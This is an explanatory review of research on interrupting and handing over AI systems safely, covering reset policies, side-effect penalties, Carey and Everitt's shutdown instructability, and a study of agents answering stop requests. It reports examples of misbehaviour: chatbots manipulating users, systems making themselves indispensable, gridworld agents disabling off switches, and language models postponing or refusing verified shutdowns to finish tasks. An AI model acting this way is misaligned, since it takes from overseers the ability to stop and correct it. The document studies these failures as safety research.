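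Timing matters more for agents that act than for programs that only answer questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that deferring to a person can recover the most before the agent has committed to a course of action, and that the benefit may shrink as side effects build up. If an assistant asks before cancelling a meeting, the user can still choose whether to keep it. Once the cancellation has gone out and colleagues have made other plans, the user may not be able to get the meeting back.

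## A robot that learns to return to a safe start

A robot can prepare for an interruption by making sure it can always return to where it began. Researchers first trained robots to do this because reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, can require thousands of attempts at the same task. Somebody usually has to put everything back after each attempt, and the robot learns nothing while it waits.

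In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. The task policy tries to do the job, and the *reset policy* is rewarded for returning the robot and its surroundings to the starting state. If the reset policy is unlikely to get back to that state after some action, the action is probably irreversible, and the robot shouldn't take it.

### Two policies and a threshold

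The warning comes from a value estimate, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which predicts how well the reset policy will do if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a successful return earns 1 and a failure earns nothing, the estimate is roughly the probability of getting back. Training then goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the robot does not carry out the action and the attempt ends at once. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an early abort.
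3. Otherwise the robot acts, the task policy learns from the result, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.
4. The reset policy takes control, tries to return to the start, and learns from how well it does.
5. If the robot has not reached the start after $N$ tries, a person puts everything back.

This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that the robot learns its recoverable set from experience. The set grows during training because the robot can return from more places as its reset policy improves.

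The estimated chance of getting back can be badly wrong in a state the robot has never visited, which is where a warning matters most. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, usually of 20 neural networks, from different random starting settings so that their estimates would tend to differ in unfamiliar states. Suppose three networks estimate the chance of getting back at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.4. Under a pessimistic rule, the robot aborts because one estimate is below the threshold. It continues under a rule based on the average, 0.53, or under an optimistic rule that requires every estimate to be below the threshold before it aborts. The choice of rule made little difference in the main simulations, but with a single network instead of an ensemble, the robot failed to learn to push a puck to a target and still needed many manual resets.

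Two of the five main simulated tasks, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg, were fully reversible. In the other three, a robot arm could knock a puck out of its reach, and a running robot and a walking robot could go over a cliff. On the puck task, the method eventually earned as much reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. The running robot needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with ordinary training and finished with a higher reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff. In a separate small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps the robot needed to solve the task.

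These are good results for reducing human work during training, but the method doesn't make the robot safe from the beginning. The robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. The method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

### From simulation to real robots

Eysenbach and colleagues wrote that the next step was to use real robots, and others have since done so. *Robot-Trains-Robot*, one of several successors listed in *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), uses a second robot as a teacher that resets the learner and protects it from harm. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine as a program. For a robot learning to plug a graphics card into a computer, the program finds the card, checks the grip by measuring force, pulls the card out and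 carries it to a parking position.

Some of this work suggests that a robot needn't restore everything. *CRONOS* (2026) reports that robots learn less efficiently when people reset the scene less often, but that much of the loss comes from the arm starting in unfamiliar positions. Moving only the arm back, which needs no human help, raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points when scene resets were fairly frequent and by 10 when they were rare. In *ReBound* (2026), which deals with fast driving, the task policy's value estimates include the time spent recovering from a collision, so the policy can learn that a crash is worse when recovery takes longer.

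*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is the hardest test so far, because it includes damage that the robot cannot undo. Its simulated tasks have a parameter, $\rho$, that makes mistakes harder to reverse without making the correct route harder to follow. In a navigation task with $\rho$ at its highest setting, nearly every run of the methods that learn without outside resets, including Leave No Trace, ended in a permanent trap. No run did in an otherwise identical task where the robot could escape. The comparison puts Leave No Trace at a disadvantage, since the original version called a person after repeated failures. Still, it shows that learning to return to a safe start helps little once the robot is in a state it cannot escape.

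Part of the reason is that even a small risk at each step accumulates over a long run. If a robot has a constant chance $\varepsilon$ of entering a trap at each step, its chance of remaining free after $t$ steps is $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. If the risk is one in 10,000 per step, the robot has a 37 percent chance of remaining free after 10,000 steps and less than a 1 percent chance after 50,000.

Shaik and Venkataraman also tried a learned safety check that overrides the task policy when a return looks unlikely. At $\rho=0.25$ it cut the share of trapped runs from 63 percent to zero, but at $\rho=0.75$ only from 89 to 88 percent. A version given perfect information about which states were recoverable was never trapped, but at $\rho=0.75$ and above it never reached the goal. In another task, a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. The software was very good at detecting that the cube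 was about to fall, but at $\rho=0.8$ the cube still fell in 95 percent of runs because the arm couldn't reach round to block it.

### When the start is the wrong place to stop

The starting state is a good place to hand over control if whoever takes over could have begun the task there and nothing important has changed since the robot started. Both conditions often hold for a robot arm at a workbench. The arm puts the parts back in their trays and returns to its rest position, and a person can then take over without knowing what it was doing.

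In many tasks, the robot doesn't need to return to its start. A delivery robot may be able to park instead of driving back to the depot, and an aircraft with a failing autopilot should go to a nearby airport rather than the one it left. Returning takes time and can add risk. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes a way to train robots to stay where they are and keep hold of an object when a stop interrupts the task. With the original control policy, the object ended up an average of 28.7 centimetres from its position at the interruption. After the new training, it moved less than 5 centimetres when the interruption came mid-task.

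Other tasks include steps that can't be undone. A cook can't unbreak an egg, and a bank may be unable to recall a payment. If a task requires such a step, a rule that permits only reversible actions forbids the task. Returning to the start can even be the most harmful choice, as when a rescue robot has just lifted a beam off an injured person and would have to put it back on them.

A state can also be safe to hand over even though the robot cannot reverse it. The arm cannot retrieve the cube that fell off the table, but a person can pick it up. Whether the robot can get back is therefore a poor test of whether its successor can continue.

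### Measuring the options that remain

Instead of protecting one state, a designer can try to protect many possible next moves. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*. Besides its main reward, the agent keeps track of how well it could do at a set of other goals, and it pays a penalty for any action that changes these abilities compared with doing nothing:

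$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $Q_i$ is the reward the agent could still earn on goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a crate blocks a robot's way and there are two other goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Shoving the crate into a corner earns 1 but reduces the two values to 4 and 6. The total change is 10 out of 20, so with $\lambda=0.67$ the robot keeps $1 - 0.67 \times 10/20$, or about 0.67. Sliding the crate sideways takes longer and earns 0.9, but it reduces only one value, from 10 to 9. The robot then keeps $0.9 - 0.67 \times 1/20$, or about 0.87, so it slides the crate.

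In the gridworld experiments, the other goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent this kind of damage. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch can do more than one that is switched off, and a penalty for losses alone would permit that. The agent left the switch alone under the full version of the penalty, which accounted for several steps ahead, but disabled it under a simpler version that compared only the next step.

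During a handover, comparing an action with doing nothing can penalise the safe choice. If an AI pilot is in a dive, doing nothing means a crash. Pulling up preserves many abilities that would otherwise be lost, so the formula penalises it as a large change. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also points out that the original method offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm.

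Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want something else done later in the same place. When the agent finishes in state $s$, it receives an extra reward

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big],$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that task would take from $s$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of future tasks. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so slower tasks count for less and impossible ones for nothing. The penalty for a side effect is the reward the agent loses by making later tasks slower or impossible.

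For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\beta$ be 1, and suppose the next task is equally likely to be putting flowers in a vase or returning to the door. If the robot breaks the vase on its way, the flower task is worth 0 and the door task, two steps away, is worth 0.81, for an average of about 0.41. If it goes around the vase, the flower task takes three steps and is worth 0.73, which raises the average to 0.77. The detour is worthwhile if it reduces the reward from the current task by less than 0.36.

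Rewarding an agent for being able to return to its start is a special case of rewarding it for being able to complete possible future tasks, with returning as the only task. Krakovna and colleagues show that this special case fails in a gridworld where the agent has to push a box aside and every route makes the exact starting state unreachable. The agent loses the reward for being able to return whatever it does, so it takes the shortest route and jams the box in a corner. When the reward covers many possible future tasks, the agent takes a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable.

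The extra reward can also make an agent interfere with other people. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eaten sushi can't be used in future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by giving the extra reward only for tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. The exact version of this method avoided both interference and side effects, but it ran out of memory in the largest gridworld. A neural-network approximation could run there, but it caused about one side effect per run.

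Both measures are about what the agent itself could do next. If a robot locks a door behind it and has the code, it keeps all its options, but a person who takes over without the code loses some.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to handover by rewarding the agent for how well others, who may have different goals and abilities, can do after it finishes. In one version the agent maximises the average of their prospects, and in another the prospects of whoever would be worst off. In an example with a shared doll, the first agent leaves the doll near most of the others, while the second puts it where the furthest one has less far to walk.

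The benefit to others can be much larger than the agent's loss. In one experiment, two agents needed the same key. Returning it lowered one agent's score by a single point and raised the other's from −123 to −33.

Under this approach, the agent receives the extra reward or penalty only when it stops, so it may do better by never stopping if it expects to leave others badly off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step has a cost, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the agent has some reliable way to finish.

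### A test with stand-in successors

The remaining step is to put a real successor in charge and see what happens. Critch and Krueger wanted AI stand-ins for early tests, perhaps a variety of them, and suggested checking how general a handover method is by running it across a suite of reinforcement-learning environments, such as OpenAI Gym. They left the details open, and one way to fill them in would be:

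1. **Tasks.** Choose perhaps 20 simulated tasks that differ in kind, such as driving, carrying a load, balancing a power supply and making payments. The handover method trains on 15 and must work on the other five without changes.
2. **Interruptions.** Order the AI system to stop at random moments and also at deliberately awkward ones, such as halfway through a lift. Give it a fixed time to prepare.
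3. **Successors.** Let ten stand-ins take over, with different skill, reaction times and information. Keep four of them out of training.
4. **Outcome.** Count serious harm from the stop order until well after the takeover. If the count began at the takeover, a method could score well by doing the damage beforehand or by never handing over.
5. **Comparison.** Repeat the runs with an immediate power-off and with a return to the start. A new method should do better than both.

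The result should be a separate harm rate for each task and successor. An average can hide the successor for whom the state is unsafe, as in this invented comparison of two methods:

| Successor | Harm with method A | Harm with method B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 0.1% | 2% |
| Slow expert | 0.1% | 2% |
| Fast novice | 0.2% | 3% |
| Slow novice | 6.0% | 3% |
| **Average** | **1.6%** | **2.5%** |

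Method A has the better average. But if the highest acceptable rate is 5 percent, method A is unsafe for the slow novice, while method B is acceptable for everyone. Adding more experts to the test would improve A's average without helping the novice. Whether a method passes should therefore depend on its worst result across all successors and tasks, including those left out of training.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this. The nearest precedent is *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023), which trained 160 agents to control four simulated walking or hopping robots, then made each agent take over partway through another's successful run. One group of agents controlling a humanoid robot failed in 3.9 percent of ordinary runs but in 81.6 percent of takeovers, even though the previous agent had been trained with the same algorithm. Each agent had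 learned its own posture for balancing and often fell when it took over from an agent with a different one. Failure rates were much lower for a four-legged robot, at about 10 percent or less.

Lan and colleagues measured how well the successor coped when the agent giving up control did nothing to help, such as slowing down or standing still first. A handover method would provide that help, but the results still give some guidance on choosing stand-ins. After a different type of humanoid agent practised taking over from one stranger, its failure rate with new strangers rose from 38 to 56 percent, probably because it had adapted too closely to that one. After practice with eight strangers, the rate fell to 11 percent. The agents' value estimates also tended to be lower in states where they went on to fail, so a successor might be able to signal that it isn't ready.

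Some newer systems also return control after taking it. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to take over from a robot that is still learning, how to correct it and when to return control, while a person can still step in. In software, AI successors can take over real half-finished work, such as a coding task.

### Stand-ins and people

The main objection to the test is that a method tuned to AI successors may not suit people. An AI successor can read every speed and position exactly and respond within a fraction of a second. A handover method trained with AI successors might therefore learn to leave a car moving fast but on a predictable course, which would be dangerous for a driver who has just looked up from a book.

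Stand-ins can also be worse than people at taking over. The humanoid agents fell over in states from which another agent had carried on successfully, so a failed takeover may only reflect the stand-in's narrow abilities. A test with AI successors can therefore be either too strict or too lenient.

Making the stand-ins more human would help, but it is hard to know which human features matter. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares models of human behaviour by using each one to train robots to receive objects from a simulated person. Its title implies that a realistic model isn't necessarily the best one to train with. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) also concerns passing objects, but it calls its simulated figure a partner rather than a human. The partner can slow down, pause or back away, and training includes a hidden delay before it starts, to prepare the robot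 for unfamiliar partners.

A variable delay would be easy to add to a handover test, but confusion is harder to simulate. A stand-in for the human operator that has access to the simulator's true state can't misread the situation as the pilots of Air France 447 did. At a minimum, the stand-in should receive only what the displays would show a person, including any faulty readings.

Researchers would then have to compare the stand-ins with people. As with a learned recoverable set, it takes about 3,000 harmless runs to show that harm is probably rarer than one in a thousand, and the test needs that many for each combination of task and successor. With 20 tasks and ten successors, that makes 600,000 runs, which is practical for software but not for volunteers. But a few dozen people could take over in a simulator from a sample of the states that each method leaves behind. If they have the most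 trouble with states that the stand-ins handle easily, the researchers should change the stand-ins before relying on the larger test.

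## A formal definition: shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt score every outcome on one scale, its value to the human, whereas a test with stand-in successors would have to count crashes, failed payments and other harms separately for each task. They use this scale to define *shutdown instructability*, a combination of three conditions, and prove that the outcome of a system meeting all three is, on average, at least neutral for the human.

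### The model

The model has five main variables:

$$D_1\rightarrow H\rightarrow D_2\rightarrow S\rightarrow U$$

- $D_1$ is what the AI system does before the human decides whether to stop it.
- $H$ is the human's request, which is 0 if the human asks for a shutdown.
- $D_2$ is the system's response to the request.
- $S$ is 0 if the system has shut down, along with any agents it created.
- $U$ is the human's utility, a number for how good the outcome is, with 0 as neutral.

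An earlier variable can also affect a later one in other ways. For example, what the system does before the request can change how much harm a shutdown would do. Carey and Everitt call a policy for the two decisions beneficial if the expected value of $U$ is at least 0.

Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. A user is equally likely to enjoy the conversation (worth 1) or dislike it (worth −1), and ending it is worth 0. The chatbot can manipulate users so that those who want to leave ask it to continue, and those who want to continue ask it to stop.

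If the chatbot doesn't manipulate users and does what they ask, its expected utility is 1/2, because only the conversations that people enjoy continue. If it manipulates users and then obeys them, its expected utility is −1/2, because only the unwanted conversations continue. If it manipulates users and then does the opposite of what they ask, its expected utility is 1/2 again.

### Three conditions

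*Obedience* means that the system always shuts down on request:

$$P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1.$$

$\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ stands for a request imposed from outside the model, whether or not the human would have made it. A system that obeys only the requests its overseer would make meets a weaker version of the condition. The difference matters if a request comes in circumstances nobody expected.

*Vigilance* means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed. If $i$ is the information the human has, and $U_{S=0}$ is the utility if the system shuts down, the condition is

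$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid i]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid i]\;\Longrightarrow\; H=0.$$

The expected values depend on what the system will actually do, so a human it has deceived about its plans may not be vigilant. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant without knowing anything, but better information reduces needless requests. Carey and Everitt require the system's policy to leave the human vigilant with probability 1. This is a lot to expect of people, since Conitzer points out that they may misjudge the system, or may judge it correctly and keep it running because they want its benefits.

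*Caution* means that shutting the system down has non-negative expected value for the human:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0.$$

The proof that these conditions make a system beneficial divides all situations into two groups. In one group, continuing would be worse than stopping. A vigilant human asks for a shutdown there and an obedient system complies, so the result is the same as if the system had simply shut down. In the other group, what the system does is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over both groups gives

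$$\mathbb{E}[U]\geq\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\geq 0.$$

Vigilance and obedience establish the first inequality, and caution is the second.

For instance, suppose two situations are equally likely, and stopping is worth 1 in both. Continuing is worth −8 in the first and 6 in the second. A system that always stops averages 1. With a vigilant human and an obedient system, the system stops in the first situation and continues in the second, for an average of 3.5.

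Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility partly by what an agent tries to do, while Carey and Everitt's conditions depend only on behaviour and its results, so testers don't need to look inside the system. But these conditions allow some manipulation. For example, a system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it if the total effect was good.

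### How a system becomes indispensable

An invented example shows why obedience and vigilance are not enough. An AI system takes over a region's electricity grid, and the crews who used to run it leave. The system runs the grid badly, so continuing is worth −10. But nobody else can run the grid any more, so shutting the system down would cause a long blackout, worth −100.

A vigilant human has no reason to ask for a shutdown, because stopping is far worse than continuing. The system would obey a request, but the human makes none and ends up at −10. The first inequality in the proof still holds, since −10 is more than −100, but the second fails. Carey and Everitt added caution to handle cases like this.

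| System | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Cautious | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that leaves users alone and obeys | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Chatbot that manipulates users and obeys | Yes | No | Yes | −0.5 |
| Chatbot that manipulates users and does the opposite | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| Grid system | Yes | Yes | No | −10 |

(The disobedient chatbot technically ensures vigilance because it always produces the outcome that users want, so they never need to ask for a different one.)

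A power company that dismisses its crews to save money creates the same dependence, even if the grid system doesn't scheme. To restore caution, the company would have to keep enough trained people, or a good enough backup controller, to raise the value of a shutdown to at least 0. It would have to pay for them every year, even if nobody ever shut the system down.

### Shutdown without a request

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which is impractical for many systems. Carey and Everitt therefore also define *shutdown alignment*, under which a system shuts down whenever it needs to, whether or not anyone has asked. Every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, and a shutdown aligned system that is also cautious is beneficial.

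Shutdown alignment can leave people with little control, since even the chatbot that manipulates its users and does the opposite of what they ask is shutdown aligned. That chatbot gets good results only if it has correctly worked out what each user wants. But Carey and Everitt prove that shutdown alignment implies a weak form of instructability under four assumptions: the system doesn't shut down every time, its own decision reliably determines whether it shuts down, it is uncertain about the human's values, and it is cautious. When a system can't be sure what people want, it can shut down at the right times only by letting them give an accurate instruction and then following it.

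Another way to check who is in control is to ask what would happen if the human's wishes changed. A system is *non-obstructive* if it would still do at least as well as a shutdown after such a change. The disobedient chatbot fails this test because, if a user came to care only about having instructions followed, its policy would score −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

Turner had suggested that non-obstruction is an underlying reason to want corrigibility, and Dennis that corrigibility might be the only way to get non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt confirm part of this by proving that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. The changes must preserve vigilance because even an obedient system can do harm if the human stops paying attention and never asks it to stop.

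The proof also shows why the definitions require certainty. If a system would disobey in even one rare situation, Carey and Everitt can construct a hypothetical human who asks for shutdown in that situation and suffers an arbitrarily large loss when the system refuses. No finite number of tests can rule out such a situation in a real system.

Non-obstruction says nothing about caution, however. The grid system is non-obstructive, because letting it continue really is better than shutting it down.

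### What existing methods leave out

Carey and Everitt use the three conditions to compare earlier methods for keeping AI systems under control. They prove that utility indifference, which compensates an agent for being shut down, produces the weaker form of instructability, but only under strong assumptions. They assume that an agent pursuing its normal goal will leave the human vigilant, that it will still be able to shut down whatever it started earlier, and that every available policy is cautious. The second assumption fails if the agent has created other agents that keep running.

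*Causal indifference* deals with the problem of preparation. The agent chooses the policy with the highest combined score in two imagined worlds, one in which someone forces the request to be "continue" and one in which someone forces it to be "shut down":

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

Here $R^N$ is the reward for normal work and $R^S$ is the reward after a shutdown request. The agent can't make either world count for more, so it has no reason to influence the request. But it has to do well in both, so it prepares for shutdown and avoids creating agents that would keep running.

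This still doesn't ensure vigilance or caution, so Carey and Everitt again have to assume both. In their theorem, $R^S$ is only a penalty for failing to shut down. It is the same whether the agent blacks out a city when it shuts down or hands the grid to a trained crew.

Both indifference methods fail in an example where the agent earns a reward for manipulating a human operator. The operator wants a shutdown half the time, and manipulation sometimes stops them from asking for one. Both agents manipulate the operator and then obey whatever request they receive. Indifference removes an agent's reason to influence the request, but doesn't give it a reason to protect the request from the side effects of its other actions. When the operator wanted a shutdown but didn't ask, the result is −4, and the average over all cases is −1/4.

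*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* gives the agent the goal of maximising the human's utility, which it must infer from the human's actions. This is the approach behind the off-switch game. Carey and Everitt prove that it achieves shutdown alignment if, among other things, the agent learns exactly what the human values and knows everything the human has observed. The approach can fail if its starting assumptions are wrong.

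In their example, an operator wants one of three actions. The agent can distort the operator's report of which one, then correct for the distortion. If its model of the distortion is wrong, it picks the wrong action and its expected utility is −2/3. An agent that left the report alone and followed it would get 2/3 whichever model was right.

Incomplete information can cause problems even when the human is fully rational. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has obtained code to do it. Only the person knows which operating system version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. If the assistant always waits for permission, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is compatible, so the best joint strategy can be for the assistant to sometimes act without asking.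 A handover has the same difficulty when the system knows the state of the task, the successor knows what should happen next, and neither can tell the other everything in time.

Carey and Everitt's own method, *constrained optimisation*, chooses the policy with the highest reward among those that are obedient, cautious and sure to leave the human vigilant. If any such policy exists, the method is guaranteed to find a shutdown instructable one, because these constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability.

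The constraints are hard to check because the agent has to understand what shutdown is, and because both vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan to help people stay vigilant, and penalties for irreversible effects could promote caution. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because guaranteeing vigilance means allowing no lapses.

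Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), describes a further obstacle. The method needs a model of what causes what, and most advanced AI systems don't contain one that people can readily use. Any information about causes that a system does contain may be spread across millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily read or change it.

### Caution as a test of the final state

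Of the three conditions, caution comes closest to a definition of a safe handover state, since it is about what happens when the system stops. But it is an average. If a shutdown is worth 1 in 99 percent of cases and −99 in the other 1 percent, its expected value is

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-99)=0,$$

so the system counts as cautious. If people accept serious harm in at most one handover in a thousand, the same system fails by a factor of ten.

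Carey and Everitt assume that the utility function already reflects people's aversion to risk. If people rate the disaster at −1,000, the average falls to about −9 and the system no longer counts as cautious. Including risk aversion in the utility function works in principle, but it leaves the decision about acceptable risk implicit in a number that few people could state with confidence. A limit on the probability of harm is easier to discuss and test.

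The average can hide a bad shutdown in two other ways. First, $U$ can include benefits from before the stop. If the grid system had already done good worth 120, a blackout that did harm worth 100 would leave a total of 20, and the system would pass. Second, the average includes moments when nobody would want to stop the system. Imagine that switching off a car's software is worth 1 in ordinary driving, which is 95 percent of the time, and −15 in an emergency. The average is still positive, at 0.2, even though switching off does harm in an emergency, when someone is most likely to need the switch.

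The theorem still holds, because it is about whether having the system is beneficial overall. But someone who takes over a task needs to know about the state at that moment. Engineers could get closer to this by applying caution separately at each moment when a stop might come and counting only what happens afterwards. Carey and Everitt note that a longer task can be split into a series of one-step problems, treating everything before a given moment as the earlier decision.

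The calculation accounts for the successor's competence only if the model includes it. Carey and Everitt stress that a system is instructable relative to a particular human, but that human is the one who requests the shutdown, not necessarily the one who takes over. At a power company, a manager may order the shutdown and engineers may have to run the grid. In the earlier example of the descending aircraft, the system would count as cautious under a model that assumes the quick pilot, even though the slow pilot would crash.

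Carey and Everitt write that, ideally, a shutdown would end the system's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. But in their model $S=0$ means only that the system has stopped, so anyone applying the model has to work out what a responsible return of control involves.

### Later formal work

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a system's goal into one under which the system accepts shutdown. The method covers obedience, but the system will keep the human informed and make shutdown harmless only if the original goal leads it to. A designer would still have to build the handover into that goal.

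In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) objects that the 2023 framework is of limited practical use because it assumes access to the human's utility. He gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: wait for the human's approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can justify violating a higher goal. He proves that in a one-round game the agent always waits for approval and reports truthfully.

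This doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still do harm, or do good while resisting correction. To show that his agent is beneficial, he assumes vigilance and caution and relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem. The agent no longer has to calculate the human's utility, but the guarantee still depends on conditions that involve it.

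His version of caution is also weaker in one respect, because it concerns only the value of an immediate shutdown in the starting state, before the agent has done anything. The grid system would pass, because switching it off the day before it took over would have harmed nobody. Only the goal of avoiding irreversible effects could then prevent dependence on the system, and it would do so only if the designers' measure of those effects counted the loss of trained crews. Waiting for approval is also a problem, because a grid or an aircraft keeps changing while a person considers each action.

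Nayebi does relax the demand for perfection. If the agent has learned its goals imperfectly, the probability of a violation in the one-round game is at most proportional to the size of the error. He extends this to longer tasks, but his guarantee of benefit there depends on a condition that looks almost impossible to satisfy, because the worst expected result of a safe step must be at least as good as the highest possible result of any single step.

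He also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For example, an agent might do nothing until some other program finishes running and then misbehave. A perfect checker would have to determine whether that program will ever finish, and mathematicians have long known that no general method can do this. The check becomes feasible when it covers only a fixed number of steps. This limit suits handover fairly well because the period between a stop order and a successor taking control is usually short.

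*Revisiting the shutdown problem* redefines the problem relative to particular circumstances, since the right way to shut down may differ between them. It replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request. It also drops the rule that an agent must not cause such a request, because it might be good for an agent to encourage one if its actions would lead to catastrophe. For handover, dropping this rule would allow a system to ask for a successor while the successor can still manage the task.

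## Stopping a software agent in the middle of a task

In practice, the parts of a software agent can stop at very different times, although shutdown is a single event in Carey and Everitt's model.

Suppose an assistant is arranging a trip to a conference. It has bought a flight and scheduled a program to buy a train ticket at 9 the next morning, when sales open. Its language model then sends two requests to ordinary software at the same time (parallel tool calls), one to book a hotel and one to email the organiser the traveller's arrival time. A second later, the user tells the assistant to stop.

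| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The assistant starts the hotel booking and the email |
| 1 second | The user asks it to stop |
| 1.2 seconds | The screen shows "cancelled" |
| 1.5 seconds | The email goes out |
| 4 seconds | The hotel confirms the room and charges the card |
| 9 a.m. the next day | The scheduled program buys the train ticket |

The email, the hotel booking and the train ticket are all *pending effects*, which are actions already started, delegated or scheduled that can still affect the world after the stop request. The shutdown is complete only when each of them has happened or someone has prevented it. Until then, more can happen even though the user sees "cancelled" and reasonably assumes otherwise.

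A stop request can take effect in two ways. The *framework*, the software that runs the tool calls and returns their results to the model, can pass the request to the model as a message. The model's response, which usually comes after the current calls have returned, then determines whether the run stops. Alternatively, the framework can cancel the run without waiting for the model. In both cases, a call that has already been sent, such as a hotel booking, may still go through. The model's response, the framework's cancellation and the end of the last pending effect are therefore separate events, and testing one reveals little about the others.

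### The model's decision

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a stop request and recorded what a model did next. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (sessions of developers working with coding agents). They tested seven models with six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests.

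The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask to have the request's digital signature checked. Software outside the model then reported whether the request came from the trusted operator. A model failed to comply if it postponed, refused or kept issuing commands. This happened in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3 percent in every setting.

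These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or malformed ones. Those replies also matter to an operator, because the agent has not confirmed that it is stopping. Counting them as failures raises the rates to 3.2, 9.7 and 3.3 percent.

The difference matters when judging the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without it, and there they did count ignored requests as non-compliance, so their two sets of published rates are not directly comparable. The share of replies that didn't register a stop is a fairer measure. On Terminal-Bench it was:

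| Model | With signature check | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check who had sent the request. The seventh, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did much worse, mostly because its replies often registered no decision, so the more complicated reply format may be part of the cause.

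Models didn't always comply with a request that had a valid signature. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant replies came after the software had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Others took a warning about the remaining budget as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

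Some of these refusals look less bad from the point of view of whoever takes over the task. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then asked to postpone it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. This counts as non-compliance in the test, but the successor would probably have preferred to receive the finished fix.

A stop rule could let an agent leave its work in a safe state without letting it finish the whole task. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard halt message under which an agent may complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". An unfinished task is not a reason to continue. Under this rule, a travel assistant that has just booked a flight could save the confirmation number but couldn't go on to book a train. Somebody still has to decide what counts as minimal for each kind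 of task.

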